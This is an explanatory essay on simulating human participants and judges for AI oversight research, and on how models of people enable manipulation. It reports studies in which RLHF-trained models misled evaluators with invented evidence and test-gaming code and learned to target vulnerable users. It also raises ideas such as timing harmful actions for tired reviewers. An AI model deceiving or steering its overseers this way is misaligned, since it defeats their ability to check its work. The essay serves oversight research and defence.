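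Newer models can respond more like people. Hoq and Weninger used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline, so the experiment measured how far people adjust to that verdict. Hoq and Weninger gave three models the same headlines and a description of each participant, then applied the same statistical tests to the human and model ratings.

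| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points for headlines that favour one's own side over the other side | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Share of variation in ratings explained by the AI verdict | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Correlation with how people's ratings shifted from headline to headline | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

All three models reproduced the finding that the AI verdict affects ratings, but a researcher who relied on Llama would have overestimated the verdict's influence by a factor of more than 50. GPT-5.2 came close on every measure, though a researcher could only know this by comparing its answers with people's. These results also come from a single experiment with short numerical answers.

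In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had 30 people and GPT-4o edit AI-written summaries of articles to suit an audience such as children or managers. They compared two ways for the AI system to learn from these edits. One gave it the last five edits as examples, and the other kept a running list of the editor's preferences. When GPT-4o was the editor, both methods outperformed a system that learned nothing, but they stopped improving after one round. With human editors, only the running list led to improvement. Even this result is doubtful, because the groups had only 8 to 13 members and people in the running-list group seemed tired and mostly just deleted sentences.

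The simulated editors' summaries for children were also almost twice as long as people's. GPT-4o rewrote summaries too readily unless the researchers first asked it whether a summary needed editing. Human reviewers of AI output more often change too little. Of the 64 people who completed the study, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of writing style, but an oversight researcher would particularly want to understand people who rush or accept whatever the AI has written.

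### Does Centaur simulate people?

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on data from participants and entire experiments left out of its training. It predicted people's choices better than models psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. A preprint called it the first true unified model of human cognition.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory, for instance, should explain why people forget a list of words, whereas Centaur gives only the probability of each answer. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating matching behaviour as a sign that the model works like the human mind.

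Binz and colleagues toned down the theoretical claim when they published the work in *Nature*. Pirolli notes that the phrase "unified model of cognition" now appears only in the conclusion, and not as a strong claim. But Binz and colleagues still state that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". This practical claim matters more for oversight, because a designer who wants to know how many errors reviewers will miss could use an accurate prediction without a theory behind it.

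Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person. In the main tests, Centaur received each participant's real earlier choices. Someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can predict this without any information about the task. A model simulating a participant has to produce every choice itself, so early mistakes affect later choices. Binz and colleagues ran some tests of this kind and considered the results humanlike. But Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that the behaviour Centaur generated by itself differed systematically from people's, and concluded that it was not yet a reliable simulator of participants.

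### When simulated answers support a claim about people

Hullman and colleagues reviewed how researchers justify using simulated participants. Most of these researchers show that the simulation matches people in one setting, then assume it will match them in a related one. The table lists the kinds of evidence the review found and a weakness of each.

| Evidence for the simulation | What can still be wrong |
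|---|---|
| It reproduces known effects | It may also show effects that people don't |
| Its effects are larger where people's are larger | They may all be too large |
| It predicts individual answers, or raters can't tell its answers from people's | Small errors may distort a comparison between groups |
| Its choices fit economic theory | People often depart from the theory |
| Experts find its answers or stated reasons plausible | The stated reasons may not be what produced the answers |
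| Its internal activity predicts brain activity | Its answers may still differ from people's |

None of this evidence shows that simulated answers can replace people's in a new study. Hullman and colleagues cite two conditions, identified by Ludwig and colleagues, that would be sufficient. One is that the model was not trained on any of the situations the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A model trained on accounts of a famous experiment may reproduce the result from memory and then fail on a new experiment. Companies rarely publish their training data, so this condition is hard to check for the most capable models. Hullman and colleagues also cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

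The other condition is that replacing people's answers with simulated ones leaves the relevant averages unchanged. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time both with debate and with a single adviser. If a simulation gives 65% for debate and 55% for the adviser, its errors average to zero, but it shows a 10-point advantage that doesn't exist. Estimates can be biased even when the model is highly accurate. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but estimates based on its labels were off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals for those estimates contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

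Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making a narrower claim. They might list 500 versions of a debate study that differ in length, topic and number of judges, pick 50 at random and run those with people. Even if the model has memorised some of the versions, the results show how accurate the simulation is across all 500, but not how accurate it is for any version outside the list.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

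A researcher can also use people to measure the simulation's error and then subtract it. Suppose 10,000 simulated judges each review an AI system's answer, and 70% approve. The researcher picks 200 of these cases at random and has people judge them too. In this subset, 68% of the simulated judges approve but only 58% of the people do. The simulation is therefore 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

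70% − (68% − 58%) = 60%.

This removes the simulation's bias on average, whatever its cause, but the size of the bias is estimated from only 200 cases. The margin of error also depends on how often the simulated judges and the people disagreed. If they disagreed in 30% of the cases, the 95% margin is about 7.5 percentage points either way. Increasing the simulated sample from 10,000 to 100,000 would reduce that margin by less than 0.1 points, whereas increasing the human sample from 200 to 800 would reduce it to 3.8 points.

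In this example the correction is less precise than the human sample alone. The reason is that simulated judges who disagree with people in 30% of cases add more noise than information. Researchers can reduce the noise by giving the simulation a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average in the subset − simulated average overall).

At λ = 1 this gives the same 60% as before, and at λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. The result is most precise when λ is about 0.39.

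| Method | Estimated approval | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated judges, uncorrected | 70% | ±0.9 points |
| 200 people | 58% | ±6.8 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 60% | ±7.5 points |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.39) | 59% | ±6.4 points |

The uncorrected simulation looks by far the most precise, but its margin of error ignores the bias. The weighted correction is as precise as a sample of about 232 people, so the 10,000 simulated judges add as much precision as about 32 extra people would. Hullman and colleagues report similar gains in practice. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions. In another study, which started with 100 people, the gain was up to 14%.

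Better models should increase these gains, but only up to a point, because people are partly unpredictable. If the simulated judges had disagreed with people in only 10% of cases, the full correction would have had a margin of about 4 points. The saving would then be worthwhile if human judgements were expensive, such as when the judges must be surgeons or security engineers.

### Looking for flaws in a study

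Simulated participants can be useful even if their answers are wrong. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find badly worded questions before a study begins. Fifty personas answer a draft survey, and a program searches the reasoning the model wrote before each answer for differences in how the personas interpreted the questions.

One survey asked how often people had encountered content made with AI. Some personas reasoned that they knew little about AI and would not recognise such content, so they answered "rarely". Others thought they would notice it and answered "often". The question therefore mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they recognise. The researcher can fix the wording without knowing how many real people would interpret the question each way.

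Hazra and colleagues compared this method with small pilot studies on people and found that it produced more new criticisms, and better ones, for a similar or lower cost. Twelve researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful. An oversight researcher could use it to check the instructions for debate judges. If some personas take "Which debater won?" to mean who spoke more skilfully and others take it to mean who had the right answer, the wording needs to change. However, the method could miss a misunderstanding that is common among people but uncommon in the model's reasoning.

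Using simulations to choose which effects to study is riskier. Many effects in the behavioural sciences are small, so even a slight bias in the simulation can create a false effect or hide a real one. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that simulated bargaining, auctions and similar situations and correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

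### Human and simulated judges in the same debates

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges evaluate COVID-19 claims. GPT-4o took on the personas of the human judges, based on their age, gender, education, political views and beliefs about the disease. GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5, also judged debates without a persona.

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
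| Qwen 2.5 without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy of judges with personas as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. But if the aim is to learn how people judge, being more accurate than people is a defect. A researcher who tested a debate protocol on these judges would expect 78% accuracy from people but get 70%.

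Matching people's accuracy isn't enough either, because an oversight researcher most needs to predict people's mistakes. GPT-4o without a persona was almost exactly as accurate as people, but it agreed with them on only 68% of the debated claims. If both were wrong on 30 out of 100 claims and disagreed on 32, they were both wrong on 14 and only the people were wrong on another 16, so GPT-4o reproduced fewer than half of the people's mistakes. With personas, agreement was 66%, and a similar calculation suggests that the AI judges shared only about 30% of people's mistakes. These estimates are rough because the calculations assume that the accuracies in the table also applied when Rahman and colleagues measured agreement.

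Personas did help when simulated judges questioned a single adviser, raising their agreement with people from 52% to 65%. A persona's value therefore depends on the task, and testing simulated judges under one protocol doesn't show how well they will work under another.

### Predicting what experts think of research

Laypeople's mistakes may be particularly hard to imitate, but language models also have difficulty predicting experts' judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. This matters because AI systems increasingly do such research themselves, and someone has to decide which projects are worth pursuing.

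The researchers often disagreed with each other. Four of them rated each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Before the discussion, one pair's preferences matched the other pair's only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

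The best model in August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%, despite being among the strongest models on other tasks. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even Fable 5's result could be luck. Baig and colleagues warn that it is difficult to rank the models with so few pairs.

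Models may do better under other conditions. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have paid too much attention to how closely each one addressed it. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. More effort might well improve the model's own judgement, but to predict these researchers, it would have to reproduce the judgements they made in about ten minutes, including whatever they overlooked.

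TASTE measures a model's agreement with experts rather than the quality of the research. A model loses a point for disagreeing with them even if the proposal it preferred later turns out to be the better one. TASTE is therefore an imperfect test of research judgement, but a fair test of whether a model can stand in for the experts.

### Predicting how people will judge more capable AI

Simulations would be most valuable for predicting how well people will oversee AI systems that don't exist yet. But such a simulation has to rely on data about how people judge today's systems. Correcting it with a sample of human judgments doesn't solve this problem, because the correction assumes that the sample comes from the same kinds of cases as the prediction, and people can't yet judge the output of a system that hasn't been built.

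Suppose people approve 30% of the flawed answers from a current system, and simulated judges approve 40%. To correct for the difference, the designer subtracts 10 percentage points from all later simulated approval rates. The next system's flaws are harder to spot, and simulated judges approve 60% of its flawed answers, so the designer predicts that people will approve 50%. If people actually approve 70%, the correction has made the prediction worse. Simulated judges approved more of the old system's flawed answers than people did, but fewer of the new system's, perhaps because the new system's arguments mislead people more than they mislead a language model.

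*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) provides some evidence on how simulations perform outside their training data. It describes 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, trained on Psych-101. Size did not limit their predictions for experiments like those in the training data, but larger models did better on unfamiliar ones. Researchers therefore can't rely on scores from familiar experiments to choose a model for new ones. The advantage of larger models is encouraging, but an unfamiliar psychology experiment differs much less from the training data than a situation involving an AI system with new abilities. Larger models also have more knowledge to exclude when they simulate someone who would be fooled.

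Researchers could test the idea by training a simulation on people's judgements of AI systems released up to 2024, using it to predict how people judge systems from 2025 and 2026, and comparing the predictions with people's actual judgements. The underlying language model would have to predate the newer systems, since otherwise its training data might describe their typical mistakes and how people reacted to them. The researchers should also use tasks with known answers, so that they can check whether the simulation predicts people's mistakes as well as how often they approve.

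If the predictions were off by 3 points for the 2025 systems and by 9 for the 2026 ones, nobody should rely on them for 2028. If the error stayed at 3 points, a designer would have some reason to trust the simulation for the next generation of systems. Even then, if debate has the threshold that Irving and Askell suspected, people's accuracy could drop sharply after changing little over the years tested, once a future system's arguments became too difficult for most judges to follow. Training the system to win a simulated judge's approval would make such a failure more likely, because the system could learn to exploit differences between the simulated judge and real people.

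## When a model of people is used to manipulate them

If a system exploits the differences between a simulated judge and real people, developers can make the simulation more accurate. The system can then learn to exploit real people's mistakes instead. In the invented example below, training rewards a system for writing the kind of summary with the highest predicted approval.

| Summary | Accurate? | Predicted approval | People's actual approval |
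|---|---|---|---|
| A string of keywords | No | 90% | 10% |
| Fluent, with an invented statistic | No | 80% | 85% |
| Plain | Yes | 75% | 80% |

At first the system strings keywords together, and anyone who reads the result can see it is useless. Once the developers correct its predictions to match what people actually approve of, the system switches to invented statistics, which most readers accept. The model of people is now more accurate, and the failure is harder to notice.

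Manipulability is how far another party can shift someone's judgement by choosing what that person sees or experiences, for reasons unrelated to whether the judgement is correct. For an overseer, one way to measure it is

share of errors approved in work optimised for approval − share of errors approved in other work.

If reviewers approve 65% of the errors in optimised work and 40% of those in other work, their manipulability is 25 percentage points. The figure depends on the setting as well as the person, because reviewers who have more time or can run the code are harder to fool. It doesn't depend on whether the system intends to deceive anyone.

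Organisations can also change their behaviour to suit the way outsiders measure it. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. In one of his examples, a crackdown on crime in Washington, DC, mainly led police to leave some offences unreported and put others in less serious categories. An AI company that has to show that its reviewers catch 90% of planted dangerous actions could plant obvious ones, and managers whose bonuses depend on a safety-culture survey could coach their staff on the answers.

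A more accurate model of people helps when a system exploits a predictor's mistakes, but it can make the problem worse when a system exploits people's own mistakes. It does little to counter Campbell's law, where the remedy is to stop organisations from controlling the measures that others use to judge them.

### The case against relying on human models

Some researchers have asked whether advanced AI should model people at all. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argued in 2019 for more practical work on AI systems that don't learn what people want or approve of. Most safety proposals at the time, including debate, had human judgement built into them. The main argument is about checking a system's work:

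1. What people would want on reflection can differ from what they approve of with limited time and information.
2. A system built on a human model knows something about what people approve of, as well as about its task.
3. Where bad work that looks good is easier to produce than good work, such a system may produce it, unless it has also correctly learned that people don't want to be fooled.
4. The people who check the work rely on the same kind of judgement that the system has modelled.
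5. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence of good work than it would be if the system knew only about the task.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers first test it on made-up cities, and its designs look reasonable. Suppose that half of the designs are good, and that engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows only about transport, the engineers might also approve 20% of the bad designs. An approved design is then good with a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the system also knows what engineers look for, they might approve 80% of the bad designs, and the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, even though they are just as careful.

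The same thing happens when a student prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. A high mark is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

Avoiding human models doesn't make the check fully independent. If engineers keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the system, they may stop at a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only once per round of testing, whereas a human model used in training can influence the system throughout.

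They also worry about ordinary programming errors. A faulty system with no model of people might pursue some abstract puzzle. In a system with a detailed model of human values, an error as simple as a reversed sign could make it pursue what people most want to avoid. A faulty system that models what people overlook could also hide its activity more easily. And if a system cares about people, others could threaten those people to extort something from it. Kumar and Garrabrant add, with less emphasis, that a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer or have aims of its own.

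They didn't consider these arguments decisive. The argument about checking is strongest when human judgement is the only test available. Engineers who measure passengers' waiting times in a simulated city have evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing a design looks.

### Predicting people and steering them

A system can predict that a reviewer will overlook something without exploiting it. To steer the reviewer, it also needs an objective that the reviewer's reaction serves and control over what the reviewer sees. This is a good reason to doubt that a predictive model is dangerous in itself. Centaur, for instance, only predicts choices. But training from human feedback supplies both the objective and the control, because it rewards approval and lets the system choose what to show.

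Two years later, Garrabrant explained his view further in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. He was concerned that someone inspecting a system's reasoning might be able to tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but not whether it was honestly trying to understand what a person wants or trying to manipulate them. A ban on all reasoning about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. He didn't mean that a system would suddenly switch from modelling people to manipulating them.

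Such a ban would rule out much useful work. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a transit network is for people to use, and that it is hard to turn a vague request into an exact one without modelling the person who made it. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. Shah thought the task mattered most, since a system needs to know much less about people for physics than for marketing, and he favoured directing AI towards tasks like physics. Avoiding human models is hardly an option for today's leading AI systems, which are language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant thought such training much more likely to produce human models than training in an artificial world.

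Human supervision also teaches a system about its supervisors. People reveal little about themselves if they mark only whether a calculation is correct, but if they also judge how the system reached its result, they show what they notice and how they think. Shah accepted this point and guessed that judging the process might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he admitted making up the number. Without feedback on its reasoning, however, a system has to discover its own way of reasoning, which people may find much harder to understand.

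Garrabrant and Shah disagreed mainly about how well people can oversee a system that models them. Shah expected oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation. He also thought keeping a system ignorant of people would become more dangerous as it grew more capable, because it could quickly learn about them once it had a reason to. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every available plan, so he wanted researchers to explore both approaches. The poor record of human reviewers since then only partly supports Garrabrant's pessimism, because Shah was also counting on tools that inspect a system's internal workings, which most of those reviewers didn't have.

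### Does this apply to the designer's model?

The argument applies to a system's model of people. An engineer's estimate that reviewers tire after 25 requests gives an AI system no information while it stays in the engineer's notes. The estimate can reach a system if the engineer builds it into the training signal or publishes it where later language models will be trained on it.

A designer's model of people can also make a check less independent even if the system never reads about that model. If a company uses the same simulated judge to train a system and to test it, the test will miss any weaknesses in the judge that the system learned to exploit during training.

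Refusing to model reviewers doesn't prevent manipulation, because their mistakes still affect the ratings and a system can learn by trial and error which mistakes earn approval. Lang and Forré's method uses a model of the evaluator's beliefs to remove the reward for fooling the evaluator. A designer's model can therefore reduce manipulation if it is accurate and developers use it to correct ratings rather than to maximise approval.

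### An adversary trained on people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a predictive model of people can be used to steer them. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to push the network's choices towards a target, and tried the adversary on new participants.

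In one task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiley face showed when they had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but could decide when. It tended to put rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose it, and on the other square when people were unlikely to choose that one. If people have an 80% chance of choosing the target every time a reward is assigned to either square, they will see about 20 of the target's rewards and only 5 of the other square's. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

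The second task required people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and to hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about how any individual was responding. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. A reviewer of AI actions faces a similar task, and a system that could choose when to attempt a harmful action could wait until late in the reviewer's shift.

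The third task was a game of ten rounds. In each round, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments to gain trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player who made random repayments. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalise earnings, and it narrowed the gap between the players. The same method can serve a benevolent aim, although the participants still don't know they are being steered.

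Success depended on having the right human model. In the task with two squares, the adversary trained on human choices steered the human model to the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm. The tasks were artificial, with stakes of a few cents, and the adversary controlled nearly everything that mattered to the participants. The results show that steering is possible under those conditions, but they don't measure how strongly an AI system could influence a trained reviewer.

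Later experiments used tasks closer to oversight. Researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. This worked in several tasks, and people often noticed nothing unusual about the explanations.

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examined adversarial steering with a much smaller, more readable network. In the task with two squares, the adversary significantly changed how people responded to choices that earned nothing, but not how they responded to rewards. A measure of people's ordinary behaviour also predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 between that measure and the disruption. George and colleagues propose using such models to detect hidden steering early, but the same information could help a manipulator choose whom to target.

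### When training on approval misleads the evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with ordinary human feedback, or a stand-in for it, and did not set out to build an adversary. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to check each of the models' answers about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that they approved.

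| Task | Training signal | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The models became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. The evaluators were no less careful, since they spent slightly more time on the programs after the models' training than before. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the work was actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

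The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. Here the designers' model of how people check programs entered the training signal. Wen and colleagues had observed that people used an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, and the trained models learned to satisfy that kind of check.

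The time limits probably made people easier to fool, and today's models are far more capable than the ones studied. More capable models may mislead people less on such tasks because they can solve them, but the problem can return on tasks they can't solve.

Later work suggests that a system can also learn whom to mislead. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and reported in late 2024 that the models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models behaved normally with everyone else, so a check of average behaviour could easily miss the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a training signal based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

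### How persuasive is AI in 2026?

An AI system instructed to persuade someone can now succeed without a badly designed check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions.

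| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

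Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did exactly as well as debaters who had practised against it. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied.

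Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion was much weaker when the AI system had to wait for an opening and conceal its aim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a small effect. By comparison, a single, openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

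Opportunities for covert persuasion were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. But this explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who did encounter the argument, the effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A brief aside may be less convincing than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

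### What this means for overseers

The obstacles that protected the chatbot's users mostly don't protect overseers. A user may never mention basic income, but an overseer has to read what the AI system says about its own work. Users who heard the chatbot's arguments heard them in only a few conversations over eight weeks, while a developer may read dozens of an agent's explanations in a day. In this respect, a review is more like the open conversation.

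Persuasion fades over months, but that also matters little to an overseer. If they approve a command because of a misleading explanation, the command may run within seconds.

Overseers have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. Their job is to look for faults, and they can often run a program or consult a source. A company can also record everything that an agent tells its reviewers and have others examine it. Most importantly, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a coding agent normally has no such instruction. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training on approval can produce a similar tendency without that instruction, but nobody has measured how large it is in the agents that companies use today.

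### Defences

Developers can keep some human checks out of training. Suppose the people whose ratings train a system approve 60% of its outputs before training and 75% after, while experts who have plenty of time, and whose ratings are never used in training, approve 55% before and 56% after. Most of the apparent improvement is then probably in the system's ability to win approval.

Such a check becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a version that is no better than the last has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and developers keep trying until one passes, the chance of a false pass within 20 attempts is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Kumar and Garrabrant described this pressure. Developers can reduce it by using the check rarely, replacing the cases each time, and including tests that don't rely on human impressions.

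Varied judges may also be harder to exploit, as Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued for debates. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary performed poorly against the wrong kind of learner, which is encouraging, but a person differs much more from a simple algorithm than from another person.

A company can limit what an AI system knows about its evaluators, such as their names, past decisions and response times. If an agent can't tell which reviewer will see a request, it can't save a doubtful request for the most lenient reviewer. But it also can't adapt its explanations to what a reviewer already knows. These limits would not stop a system from using general knowledge about people, as the adversary that changed only the order of symbols did.

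Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest also limiting the length and pace of an agent's explanations. This would remove much of the agent's persuasive advantage over a human expert. But a human expert can also be very persuasive, and a short explanation may omit something the reviewer needs.

Velez and colleagues recommend that outsiders regularly give chatbots the same prompts and look for changes in the answers. Auditors could test reviewers similarly by showing them the same flawed changes to a program with either the agent's own summary or a neutral one. If reviewers approve 50% of the flawed changes with the agent's summary and 30% with the neutral one, the agent's wording has raised approval by 20 percentage points. Someone other than the company should choose the flawed changes, because a company that has to publish the result would have a reason to pick changes whose flaws no summary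 could hide.
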